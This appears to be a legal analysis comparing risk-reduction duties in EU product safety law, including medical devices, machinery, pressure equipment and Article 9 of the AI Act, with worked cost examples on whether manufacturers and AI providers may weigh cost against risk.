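The most official support for the argument is Annex C.4 of ISO/TR 24971. The annex keeps the 2007 standard's test of an "unsound economic proposition", which it explains as a device that has become "too expensive and therefore unavailable". Cost counts only to the extent that it affects human health, and the annex relates economic practicability to benefits for public health and society as a whole. It also keeps the old warning about "unnecessary risk". Fraser and Bello y Villarino infer that considering economics is different from using it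 to justify such risk. They are right, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether a risk is unnecessary. The most workable reading is that manufacturers may count patients' loss of access but not their own loss of profit.

Annex C.4 can be stricter or more lenient than ALARP. ALARP lets the manufacturer omit the €2,000 controller however rich the hospitals are, whereas Annex C.4 allows this only if the price would put the pump out of patients' reach. A €500 controller would cost €5 million in total, which is under the €6 million limit, so ALARP would require it. Annex C.4 might not, if hospitals couldn't pay the extra €500.

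It is doubtful that the passage on economic practicability applies in the EU. The guidance is for manufacturers worldwide, including those whose policy is ALARP. In its example of a policy of reducing risk as far as possible, the only test is whether "technically practicable measures" would reduce the risk without affecting the device's intended use or benefit. In *14971 and AFAP*, a reply on a forum for regulatory professionals, O'Leary (2023) explains that ALARP covers both technical and economic practicability, while "as far as possible" covers only technical practicability. He adds that the 2021 European amendment to ISO 14971 ties a manufacturer's policy to Annex I of the regulation.

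Other passages in the guidance are inconsistent about cost. It forbids manufacturers to weigh residual risks against "business advantages or economic advantages" in a benefit-risk analysis, yet states that the people making that analysis should take the economic context into account. It also still describes manufacturers as reducing risks "in a reasonably practicable way". These last two passages give some support to a manufacturer that wants to consider cost, but the guidance cannot override the regulation.

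The argument is hard to make under the regulation, because section 8 counts only the benefits of a device in use, not those of a pump that a hospital couldn't afford. It is stronger when a safety measure would take a device off the market and patients have no substitute, since it is then easier to say that the measure destroys the benefit. The infusion pump is far from that case, because it has several rivals and its buyers include wealthy hospitals.

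### Keeping the cost analysis in another file

A manufacturer might avoid all these arguments by never mentioning cost to the notified body. In *How to Approach Risk Management Under ISO and MDR Updates*, a trade magazine column, Anastassova (2020) advised manufacturers that want to consider economic impact to "create a separate document for that purpose" and keep such considerations out of the risk analysis. She was a regulatory manager at StarFish Medical, whose own guide, *Medical Device Risk Management*, likewise says that economic impacts should not influence risk decisions under the EU duty. She also told manufacturers to prove that they had considered and implemented "all possible risk control options", which is stricter than the regulation because it leaves out the benefit-risk qualifier.

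Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe this as advice to conceal cost-benefit analyses, which is harsher than her words justify. Every company needs budgets, and the pump's manufacturer could properly use a business file to compare two suppliers of the same controller. The practice becomes concealment when the manufacturer uses that file to decide what goes into the pump.

Suppose the separate document records that management rejected the controller because it cost €2,000. The engineers cannot give this reason in the risk file, so they have to leave the controller off the list of options, describe it as beyond the state of the art, or write that it would introduce new faults. If they leave it off the list, the notified body may never learn that it was an option. If they cite new faults that they do not expect, the risk file is false. Recording the cost separately does not make the pump lawful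 either, because the regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk, not merely to keep prices out of the risk file.

The strict duty gives manufacturers a reason to hide a calculation that ALARP encourages them to show. In Britain, the manufacturer would use the comparison of €20 million with €6 million as its defence, and an inspector could challenge the value placed on an injury or the factor of 3. Under the EU regulation, the same comparison would be evidence of a breach. Fraser and Bello y Villarino are right to count this against the strict wording, but ALARP does not fully solve the problem, because British duty-holders can choose favourable figures and most never do an explicit calculation.

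### What the strict wording still changes

The little public evidence on enforcement consists largely of notified bodies' stated expectations and practitioners' accounts of what they have seen. One consultant's column does not prove that many firms hide their cost analyses. O'Leary's impression is that most notified bodies apply sections 2 and 8 of Annex I, neither of which refers to cost. But the 2014 paper told auditors to check compliance mostly by inspecting documents, and it is much easier to tell from a document which measures a manufacturer adopted than why it left another out.

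The Commission's 2025 proposal aimed to cut manufacturers' costs but apparently left section 2 unchanged. If notified bodies regularly forced manufacturers to add €20 million controllers, the industry would probably have demanded a change to section 2, and the Commission would probably at least have considered it. Most manufacturers therefore probably stop at the state of the art and most notified bodies let them, though this evidence is indirect.

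Even so, the wording changes what a manufacturer can defend. Under ALARP, it could keep selling the pump without the controller as long as the controller cost more than €600. In the EU, it must give a technical or medical reason for leaving the controller out, or point to what its rivals do. Those defences may fail when a competitor launches a pump with two controllers that works well, or when an investigator finds the business file after an accident. To avoid that exposure, a prudent manufacturer might fit an €800 controller, whose cost is moderately disproportionate, but would be less likely to fit one costing €2,000.

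For cheap measures such as the sensor, the strict duty adds nothing to ALARP. It should still catch a manufacturer that stops reducing a risk once it has scored it as acceptable, as long as the notified body looks beyond the score. The wording probably matters most for new kinds of device, which have no standards or similar products for comparison. The manufacturer of the first pump of its kind could not point to rivals that had left the controller out, and its notified body would have little to judge by except section 2 and the manufacturer's own account of what was possible.

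## Risk-reduction wording in other EU product safety laws

EU product law has no common formula for how far manufacturers must reduce risk. Pressure equipment law uses "reasonably practicable", a phrase the Commission once challenged in British workplace law. Since 1989, machinery law has used "as far as possible", as device law does, yet the Commission tells machine makers that they may consider cost. These differences seem to come more from the history of each text than from any policy on cost. They now also matter for AI, because legislators decided in July 2026 to regulate high-risk AI in machines mainly through machinery law.

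### The formulas compared

At the end of 2026, Directive 2006/42/EC still applies to machinery, and the European Commission has published a guide that reprints its text with comments. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is due to replace it in January 2027. *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) covers pressure equipment such as steam boilers, gas tanks and pressure cookers.

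| Law | How far the maker must go | Qualifier on the state of the art or cost | Where the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" | State of the art; "technical and economic requirements" | Formula and state of the art in Annex I; economics in recital 14 |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks" | State of the art; "technical and economic requirements" | Formula in Annex III; economics in recital 49 |
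| Pressure Equipment Directive 2014/68/EU | "eliminate or reduce hazards as far as is reasonably practicable" | State of the art, current practice, and "technical and economic considerations" consistent with a high degree of protection | All in Annex I |
| Personal Protective Equipment Regulation 2016/425 | Protect the wearer up to the point where more protection would prevent effective use | Almost the same as for pressure equipment | All in Annex II |
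| Explosive Atmospheres Directive 2014/34/EU | Prevent explosive atmospheres if possible, then prevent ignition, then limit any explosion | Makers must use new technical knowledge as far as possible and without delay | All in Annex II |
| Toy Safety Directive 2009/48/EC | Toys must not endanger anyone in foreseeable use, given how children behave | None in the general duty | Article 10 |
| Cyber Resilience Act 2024/2847 | Ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks | None beyond the word "appropriate" | Annex I |
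| General Product Safety Regulation 2023/988 | Sell only products with no risk, or with the minimum risks compatible with their use | Risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection | Articles 3 and 5 |

The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products that have no specific safety law, differs most from device law. Under Article 6, a product does not count as dangerous just because a safer version is feasible. For example, an acceptably safe folding ladder remains lawful even if wider feet would prevent a few more falls. A literal duty to reduce risk as far as possible would require the maker to fit them.

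The law on protective equipment requires makers to add protection only up to a practical limit. For example, a butcher couldn't hold a knife in a glove thick enough to resist any blade, so the maker need not go that far. This limit resembles the benefit-risk qualifier in device law, because extra protection is pointless once it defeats the product's purpose. But the annex to the protective equipment law also lets makers take economic considerations into account, which the 2017 device regulation does not.

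The directive on explosive atmospheres is more precise about redundancy. Equipment in its strictest category must either have two independent means of protection or remain safe after two independent faults. Under a similar rule, the maker of an infusion pump would know how many controllers to fit, which "as far as possible" does not specify. But legislators have to know the technology well enough to choose the number.

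### "Reasonably practicable" in pressure equipment law

Section 1.2 of Annex I to the Pressure Equipment Directive sets out the usual three steps for manufacturers, but the first requires them to eliminate or reduce hazards only "as far as is reasonably practicable". Under the fourth preliminary observation in the same annex, the requirements are to be interpreted in a way that takes account of "technical and economic considerations" that are "consistent with a high degree of health and safety protection".

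Directive 93/42 on medical devices contained almost the same sentence about economics, but only in a non-binding recital. In pressure equipment law, the sentence is in the binding annex and governs how authorities must read all the requirements that follow, including the duty to eliminate or reduce hazards.

This is good evidence that EU legislators do not generally object to weighing cost in product safety. It also undermines any claim that "reasonably practicable" is inherently too weak for EU law. The Commission's objection in the British case concerned a particular directive, whose drafters had refused to include the phrase.

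The directive does not, however, adopt the British test. EU law is written in many languages, all equally authentic, and the Court interprets its terms independently of any national legal system. The annex does not mention gross disproportion or require the manufacturer to prove it. If a third pressure sensor on a boiler costs €2,000 and would prevent harm worth €1,000, ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 requires the sensor, because the manufacturer may refuse only if the cost exceeds €3,000. The directive sets no factor, so a manufacturer could argue that paying twice the value of the benefit is not reasonable.

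However, the directive allows economic arguments only where protection is already high. If the boiler did not meet that condition, its maker could not reject the sensor because of its price, even at €50,000. The British *Edwards* test itself has no such rule, although regulators can prohibit an activity whose risk remains intolerable.

The more specific requirements leave manufacturers less freedom than the general formula. For example, the directive requires a vessel with a quick-opening access door to have a device that keeps the door shut while the pressure or temperature is dangerous. Designers must also apply safety factors that "eliminate fully any uncertainty" about manufacture, operating conditions and materials. The observation about economics applies to these requirements too, but it would be hard to argue that a vessel without this device offers a high degree of protection.

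Small or low-pressure equipment below the directive's thresholds is exempt from the annex, but its maker must still follow the "sound engineering practice" of a member state and ensure safe use. This is a third way to decide when a maker may stop reducing risk, and it resembles the British regulators' reliance on good practice.

### "As far as possible" in machinery law

The 2006 Machinery Directive kept the risk-reduction wording of its 1989 predecessor. It also kept the two passages that soften that wording, the annex's principle on the state of the art and the recital on "technical and economic requirements".

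The April 2024 edition of the Commission's guide explains how these passages work together and rejects the idea that the requirements are absolute "irrespective of economic cost". To meet the state of the art, a maker must use the most effective technical means available at the time, at a cost that is reasonable given the total cost of that category of machinery and the seriousness of the harm. Cost matters more where the injury would be minor and fully recoverable. Where an adequate solution already exists and the risk is a fatal injury, the guide describes the cost barrier as "extremely high", which presumably means that only an extreme cost could excuse a maker for leaving the solution out.

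As in Britain, this duty balances cost against risk with a bias toward safety, but the guide's test also depends on the price of the machine. Suppose a €200 guard would prevent the same number of bruised fingers on a €400 bench saw as on a €40,000 industrial saw. The result under ALARP is the same for both saws, because the cost and the risk are the same. Under the guide, the maker of the bench saw has a stronger case for leaving the guard off, because it adds 50% to the price of that saw but only 0.5% to the price of the industrial one. Cheap machines may therefore be less safe than expensive ones.

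The guide's explanation also mentions the severity of the harm but not its probability. Read literally, it would set the same barrier for a one-in-a-billion chance of death as for a one-in-a-thousand chance. The Commission probably did not intend this, because the directive defines risk as a combination of probability and severity and requires manufacturers to estimate both. But the guide gives no figure for what is reasonable at any level of risk, so manufacturers have little basis for calculating it.

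Harmonised standards fill much of that gap. The guide treats such a standard as a good indication of the state of the art when the committee adopts it, because manufacturers and other interested parties have agreed on it. A manufacturer that chooses another solution must provide at least the same level of safety, so it can't use cost to justify falling below the standard. In effect, the committee has already weighed the cost for the whole industry, and an individual manufacturer weighs it mainly where no standard applies or where better technology has appeared since the standard was adopted.

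According to the Commission, makers must adopt a more effective solution when it becomes available at a reasonable cost, but they need not use solutions that are still at the research stage. A firm that builds a series of machines to one design must upgrade that design, but may take the time needed to change production. Makers must also exhaust the possible safe design measures, such as replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid, before relying on guards or warnings.

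The legal basis for considering cost is weaker than the guide suggests. Recital 14 mentions the state of the art and economic requirements separately, but the binding principle in the annex refers only to the state of the art. The guide brings cost into that principle by treating economics as part of the state of the art.

The Commission's position on medical devices is hard to reconcile with the treatment of machinery. Directive 93/42 used the same wording as machinery law, and its recital was more explicit about economics. If a general recital can bring cost into machinery law, the device recital should have done so more easily for devices, yet the 2012 annexes to ISO 14971 did not take it into account. The inconsistency no longer helps device makers much, because the 2017 regulation dropped the recital.

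How each reading came about may explain part of this. The Commission can add an interpretation to the machinery guide once its Machinery Working Group has approved it. Member states sit in that group, and manufacturers, trade unions, standards bodies and notified bodies attend as observers. In the device sector, notified bodies and manufacturers wrote their own paper to reintroduce cost as a consideration, and the Commission never accepted it.

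### What the new Machinery Regulation changes

The 2023 regulation replaces the first step with "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks". The old wording let a maker either eliminate or reduce a risk, as long as it went as far as possible. Makers must now eliminate the hazard if they can. A maker that could replace a flammable fluid with a non-flammable one can no longer justify keeping it by arguing that using less of it reduces the risk of fire just as well.

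"Minimise" sets no obvious limit either. On its own, it could require the lowest achievable risk whatever the cost, which would be at least as strict as "as far as possible". But recital 49 of the EU regulation repeats the old recital on technical and economic requirements almost word for word. The Commission's reading, which allows cost to be considered, is based on that sentence, and legislators who wanted to end that reading would hardly have kept it. The guide's approach will therefore probably survive the new wording.

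The rest of the annex suggests that the drafters did not choose the wording of each duty with great care. Manufacturers must reduce an operator's discomfort and stress to "the minimum possible", but they need only reduce the vibration that reaches the seat to the lowest level that is "reasonably possible", and there is no obvious reason for the weaker duty. They must reduce the risks from noise and from the machine's vibration to the lowest level, taking account of technical progress and the available means. Accessible parts must have no sharp edges "insofar as their purpose allows".

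### Policy or drafting history

A reasonable policy argument for treating medical devices differently is that the patient who bears a device's risk usually also receives its benefit. The law can therefore require manufacturers to stop adding safety measures when more would harm treatment. A metal press has no comparable benefit for the worker who might lose a hand in it, so legislators need another stopping point for machines, and cost is an obvious candidate.

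This argument explains why machinery law might mention economics, but not why its formula matched the one in device law for decades. Nor does it explain the difference between machinery and pressure equipment, since both can seriously injure workers and neither offers a medical benefit. Concern for small firms doesn't explain much either, because they make up about 98% of machinery companies, according to a recital in the 2023 regulation, and almost as large a share of device companies.

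The stricter wording does not always apply to the more dangerous equipment, as a packaging machine with a compressed-air tank shows. The pressure directive sorts equipment into four categories of increasing hazard and excludes equipment in the lowest category if machinery law covers it. If the machine has a small tank in that category, machinery law requires the maker to reduce the risk that it bursts "as far as possible". If the tank is large enough for a higher category, the pressure directive applies to it and requires the maker to reduce the risk only as far as is "reasonably practicable". A deliberate policy would not give the softer wording to the tank that can do more damage. The larger tank is not necessarily less safe, however, because the pressure directive makes up for the softer wording with detailed technical requirements.

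A better explanation is that drafters reused wording from earlier laws. Device law shares its three steps with the 1989 machinery law. The 2014 pressure equipment directive is a recast of one from 1997, and its sentence on economics closely resembles the recital in the 1993 device directive. Drafters seem to have put familiar sentences sometimes in an annex and sometimes in a preamble, without settling what role cost should play across product law. This conclusion rests mainly on comparing the texts, and negotiators may have had reasons that the texts do not record. Still, a small difference in wording does not prove that legislators meant to include or exclude cost.

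### Which formula will govern AI in machines

The AI Act originally placed machinery in Section A of its Annex I, where a high-risk AI system has to meet the Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, moved machinery to Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in that section, including the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and a rule on testing in real-world conditions. Article 9, which contains the duty to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible", does not apply directly.

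Legislators cited the overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the change as giving priority to a sector-specific approach. AI in machines will still be regulated, because the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements start for other products. An explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly notes that the omnibus does not apply in Great Britain.

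Until those additions apply, the maker must follow the general machinery formula and eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks. The Machinery Regulation also has requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times. These requirements contain no risk-reduction formula of their own.

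The position after August 2028 is less certain. The omnibus requires the new provisions to "reflect" the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including those on risk management, and to ensure a consistent level of protection, but it doesn't require the Commission to copy the Act's wording. The Commission could insert "as far as technically feasible" into the machinery annex, or decide that "minimise risks" already achieves the same result.

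The choice would matter for a warehouse robot that uses AI to detect people. Suppose it sometimes fails to detect a crouching worker and bumps into them, causing a bruise. A second sensor would prevent most of these collisions but would add €5,000 to the price of a €20,000 robot. Under the cost-tolerant reading of machinery law, the maker could probably leave the sensor out because the injury is minor and the cost is large. A literal reading of "technically feasible" would require the maker to fit it. If the Commission added the AI Act's formula only for AI, the maker could still leave out a €5,000 brake that prevented the same bruises, because the brake would fall under the general machinery formula.

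Copying the AI Act's words might not settle whether cost counts, because recital 49 applies to the essential requirements in general. A manufacturer could argue that the recital covers the new requirements too, so economic requirements matter even for AI. The opposing argument is that this would protect workers less than the AI Act does, and the omnibus does not allow that. If Article 9 does exclude cost, the opposing argument is stronger, because the duty to ensure consistent protection is in a binding article, while the economic language is only in a recital. The Commission could avoid the dispute by stating in the new provisions whether cost counts.

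Until the Commission cites machinery standards for AI or adopts common specifications, a machinery maker can follow the standards written for the AI Act and gain a presumption of conformity with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. The committees that write the AI Act's standards may therefore be the first to decide, in practice, when a robot maker can stop reducing risk, even though Article 9 no longer applies to the robot.

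Pressure equipment stays in Section A. If a boiler uses high-risk AI to keep its pressure within safe limits, its maker will have to reduce risks as far as "reasonably practicable" under the pressure directive and "as far as technically feasible" under the AI Act. The omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because a Section A law already provides equivalent or higher protection. To relieve the boiler maker of Article 9's duty, the Commission would have to conclude that the pressure directive protects people at least as well. That conclusion would be hard to justify from the general wording of the two laws if "technically feasible" excludes considerations of cost.

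## "As far as technically feasible" in Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Parliament proposed the phrase in 2023, along with several references to reasonableness and proportion that the final text leaves out. The final wording supports a strict reading, under which cost is not normally a reason to omit a measure. A court might still use the EU principle of proportionality to excuse providers from extremely expensive measures. No court has ruled on this, and the first providers do not have to comply until December 2027.

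### From "possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission based much of Article 9 in its April 2021 proposal on the medical device regulation, including the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible". It left out the definition that lets device makers stop when further reduction would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who compared the drafts in 2023, found no explanation for the omission and inferred that the Commission wanted a narrow reading. A simpler reason may be that the ratio means much less when one person gets the benefit and another bears the risk. When an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, the employer gets most of the benefit and a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the harm, whereas a patient with a medical device both benefits from it and bears its risk.

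| Version | Risks covered | How far design must reduce them | Test for residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Known and foreseeable risks | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Council, 2022 | Risks "most likely to occur" that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament, 2023 | "Reasonably foreseeable" risks, and "significant" ones that emerge after sale | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
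| Final text, 2024 | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate | "in as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |

The final text drops the Council's phrase "most likely to occur", which would have excluded rare but catastrophic failures from Article 9. It keeps the Council's other limit almost word for word. It also adopts Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" and its requirement that risk management measures be "appropriate and targeted".

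Parliament had proposed that providers weigh measures against the system's potential benefits and goals, and aim for an "appropriate and proportionate implementation" of the Act's requirements. The final Article 9 does not mention weighing benefits, asks for an "appropriate balance" instead of a proportionate implementation, and omits "reasonably" from the test for residual risk. Negotiators drop words for many reasons, so any one of these changes proves little. But they all point the same way, which makes it hard to argue that the final text implies a general test of reasonableness that Parliament proposed and did not get.

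### Where proportion can enter the final text

The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page on its AI Act Service Desk, gives the wording as it stood in July 2026. Several passages in paragraphs 2 to 5 allow for proportionality, though not all of them allow cost to be considered.

Under paragraph 2, the provider identifies the risks that its system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, evaluates them, and adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures. "Appropriate" here more naturally means that the measure fits the risk than that it is affordable. For example, a stronger password policy would not be an appropriate measure against biased training data. On its own, paragraph 2 requires measures only against risks that arise in intended use. The duty to reduce risk in paragraph 5 is wider and covers every risk the provider has identified and evaluated under paragraph 2, including the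 risks of foreseeable misuse.

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through development, design or adequate technical information. A provider could argue that this excludes risks that would be ruinously expensive to reduce, but that reading is too broad. It would also exempt those risks from the acceptability test, so the provider could sell a dangerous system because making it safe cost too much.

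The list of remedies in paragraph 3 also works against the provider, because Article 9 covers a risk if any one of them is reasonable. Suppose a tool that grades exams misreads some handwriting. Better recognition would cost €5 million, but the provider could cheaply tell schools to check handwritten answers. Because that instruction is reasonable, Article 9 covers the risk, and paragraph 5 requires whatever design improvement is technically feasible. Paragraph 3 more plausibly separates the risks a provider can influence from those that depend entirely on other people, such as a school's decision to publish its pupils' grades.

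Paragraph 4 requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact, so that they minimise risks more effectively "while achieving an appropriate balance" in implementing them. The requirements include data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and they can conflict. Detailed logs help an investigator reconstruct why a system refused somebody a loan, but they also store more personal data that a thief could steal, so the provider has to settle on a sensible amount of logging. Reading the paragraph as balancing safety against the provider's expenses is much harder to justify, because it does not mention cost and its stated aim is to minimise risk. Still, "balance" implies that a provider need not push every requirement to its technical limit, which makes this paragraph the strongest support in Article 9 for a proportionate approach.

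Paragraph 5 requires providers to identify the "most appropriate" measures, use "adequate" design, and add protective measures and training "where appropriate". This wording lets providers choose how to address a risk. Even on the strictest reading, a provider can pick the cheaper of two designs that remove the same risk equally well. But the wording does not clearly permit a provider to leave in place a risk that a feasible design would remove.

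Article 8 also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when meeting any of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Recital 64 calls for measures that are "proportionate and effective". This phrase is the AI Act's closest equivalent to the old device recital on economic considerations, but it is vaguer because it does not mention economics. A recital also cannot override a clear article.

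### Reducing a risk and accepting what remains

Paragraph 5 requires the provider both to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and to ensure that the residual risk, from each hazard and overall, is acceptable.

Suppose an AI system decides which emergency callers get an ambulance first. It ranks one cardiac arrest in 50 as low priority, and no known technique does better. The provider has reduced the risk as far as it can, but the residual risk may well be unacceptable. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, explains that a provider may not market a system if its residual risk is unacceptable. Now suppose the system makes this mistake only once in 5,000 cases, far less often than human dispatchers do, and a different training method would halve the rate. The residual risk is probably acceptable, but the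 provider has not reduced it as far as technically feasible.

Article 9 does not list the factors that make a risk acceptable. The benefits of the system probably count, since nobody can sensibly judge an ambulance system without asking how callers would fare without it. But an intolerable risk does not become tolerable because it would be expensive for the provider to remove. British regulators take the same view of risks in their highest risk band.

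The missing word "reasonably" may affect disputes over this judgement. Under Parliament's wording, a provider could have defended itself by showing that a reasonable firm might have reached the same conclusion. Under the final text, an authority has a stronger case for substituting its own view. The provider makes the judgement first, and for many high-risk systems no notified body checks it before sale.

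The duty to reduce risk in Article 9 applies to every risk within the article, not only to those that fail the provider's criteria. The article therefore doesn't support merging the two tests by scoring each risk and stopping once the score falls below a set threshold, though providers will be tempted to do this. The device directives didn't support the practice either, and the Commission objected when device makers used it before 2010.

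### The critique of the draft

Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's wording, "as far as possible", but most of their criticism applies equally to a strict reading of "technically feasible". They mainly object that the duty has no stopping point. They think this is at least as serious for AI as for medical devices, because AI risks emerge unpredictably and a provider can always add one more measure. It can run another million test cases, collect more training data or add a second model to monitor the first. They contrast this open-ended duty with the Commission's promise, in the memorandum to its proposal, to regulate AI without "disproportionately increasing the cost" of bringing it to market.

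They expect providers to stop reducing risk once they reach the state of the art, as device makers do, and they object that the term is circular. For AI specifically, they also worry that if the state of the art means good industry practice, smaller firms will look to the largest technology companies, which have spent the most on research into responsible AI. In early 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept and speed up its product reviews to keep up with OpenAI. A standard that follows industry practice can therefore fall for purely commercial reasons.

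Fraser and Bello y Villarino's last objection is that a strict duty still involves value judgements, even though it seems to depend only on what is possible. If the state of the art and the technical standards set the real limit, then standards committees decide how much discrimination or intrusion the public has to bear. They describe these committees as made up largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights, and quote the Commission's statement from 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

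Later events partly support them. In November 2026, after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that all current projects are subject to confidentiality rules. But the confederation itself has helped draft the standard on risk management, so industry is not the only interest represented on the committee.

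It is just as hard to settle who decides under the approach that Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer. They wanted providers to make reasonable judgements based on the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions and the effect of those precautions on the system's usefulness. The provider weighs these factors first, and it has an interest in keeping its costs down. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept this, and even credit the strict wording with signalling that regulators "will not tolerate cowboys". They propose to address the problem with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. The final Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 9, but the article no longer mentions the external stakeholders whom Parliament wanted providers to involve.

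### Three readings of the phrase

An invented example shows how much depends on the interpretation. A provider sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Over its lifetime, the current version would wrongly reject 1,000 qualified people because illness has left gaps in their careers. The engineers propose three measures, each on top of the one before:

| Measure | Cost | Wrong rejections prevented | Cost per rejection prevented |
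|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on better data | €350,000 | 700 | €500 |
| Add a second model that rechecks every rejection | €2 million | 200 | €10,000 |
| Rebuild the tool on a new architecture | €40 million | 20 | €2 million |

If avoiding a wrong rejection is worth €5,000, the retraining is worth ten times its cost, the second model costs twice what it is worth, and the rebuild costs 400 times what it is worth. The €5,000 figure is more questionable than a price for a physical injury, because discrimination also violates a right, but any weighing of cost needs a figure like it.

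On the cost-blind reading, the provider must take all three measures, since its engineers know how to carry them out. The ordinary meaning of the words supports this reading, because "technically" limits feasibility to what technology allows. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 made the same distinction between technical and economic practicability.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act provides stronger evidence. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content by methods that are effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account "the costs of implementation". Article 9 uses almost the same phrase but does not mention cost. A provider could reply that Article 50(2) shows that feasibility and cost are compatible, but the reference to cost would have been unnecessary if "technically feasible" already included it.

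The missing benefit-risk qualifier is a bigger problem for this reading than the expense. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to detect fraud. The system catches 900 of 1,000 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 500 honest people. A more cautious setting would catch 600 and wrongly flag 100. The change is technically trivial and reduces the risk, so on a literal reading the provider must make it, and must then keep making the setting more cautious until the system catches almost nobody, which legislators cannot have intended. Article 9(6) partly addresses this by requiring testing to ensure that systems perform consistently for their intended purpose. That rules out a useless fraud detector but does not settle whether catching 600 cases is enough. Parliament's proposal to weigh measures against benefits would have dealt with the problem directly.

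On the **relaxed** reading, "feasible" means feasible for a business in practice, so the provider retrains the model but may reject the second model as not worth the money. Many practitioners will probably assume something like this, given that van Vroonhoven explained even "as low as reasonably practicable" as "technically feasible in practice". Scholars also look for proportionality in the enacted text. For instance, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting control measures to different risk scenarios.

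Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought Parliament's phrase was workable only if lawyers "read down" its literal meaning in light of the other references to reasonableness in Parliament's version of Article 9. The final text omits several of those references. Those that remain mostly concern which risks the article covers and which measures are suitable for them, so they provide little support for an ordinary cost-benefit test.

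They also preferred "technically feasible" because the Commission had no documented history of interpreting it literally, as it had with "as far as possible". That may be true, but in 2007 Advocate General Mengozzi had used the idea of technical feasibility specifically to exclude cost. His opinion on the workplace directive is no precedent for Article 9, but it weakens the argument that replacing "possible" with "technically feasible" must have relaxed the duty, because he used one phrase to explain the other.

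Under the EU principle of proportionality, a burden must be suited to its aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessive in relation to it. A provider could ask the Court to strike down Article 9 on this ground, but judges give legislators wide discretion and would be unlikely to agree. The principle is more useful for interpreting Article 9, because when a provision is ambiguous, courts prefer the reading that respects proportionality. They might accept that the provider must spend €2 million on the second model, but find that €40 million to prevent 20 rejections is excessive and therefore not "feasible" within the meaning of the Act.

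The precautionary principle, by contrast, supports further risk reduction when the evidence is uncertain. If the engineers cannot tell whether the second model would prevent 50 rejections or 350, precaution favours adding it. In 2020, Parliament called for this principle to be at the heart of any AI framework. Cost still matters under the principle, since the Commission's 2000 communication on precaution told public authorities to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Fraser and Bello y Villarino sensibly conclude that cost may count but should carry less weight than risk. Together, the two principles lead to something close to ALARP.

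EU lawyers already interpret other AI rules this way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the code for general-purpose models, considers wording, context and purpose, and then proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision must have practical effect. Applied to Article 9, *effet utile* limits the role of proportionality. If any large expense excused a provider, "technically feasible" would mean no more than "reasonably practicable", and the legislators' choice of stricter wording would have no practical effect.

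Courts seem most likely to accept this last reading, in a form much closer to the cost-blind reading than to the relaxed one. A provider would have to take every feasible measure and could plead cost only in extreme cases. This prediction is uncertain because Britain relied on proportionality in the 2007 workplace case, and neither Mengozzi nor the Court answered the argument.

### The draft standard

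Most providers will not study these readings if they can follow a harmonised standard instead. A joint committee of CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, has drafted a standard called *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The providers of an employer's ranking tool and an ambulance dispatch system would therefore follow the same procedure but set different limits.

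The draft sets out much the same procedure as ISO 14971. It differs most in its definition of harm, which includes interference with fundamental rights even if the victim suffers no loss and never finds out. Covert surveillance, for example, can interfere with a person's privacy.

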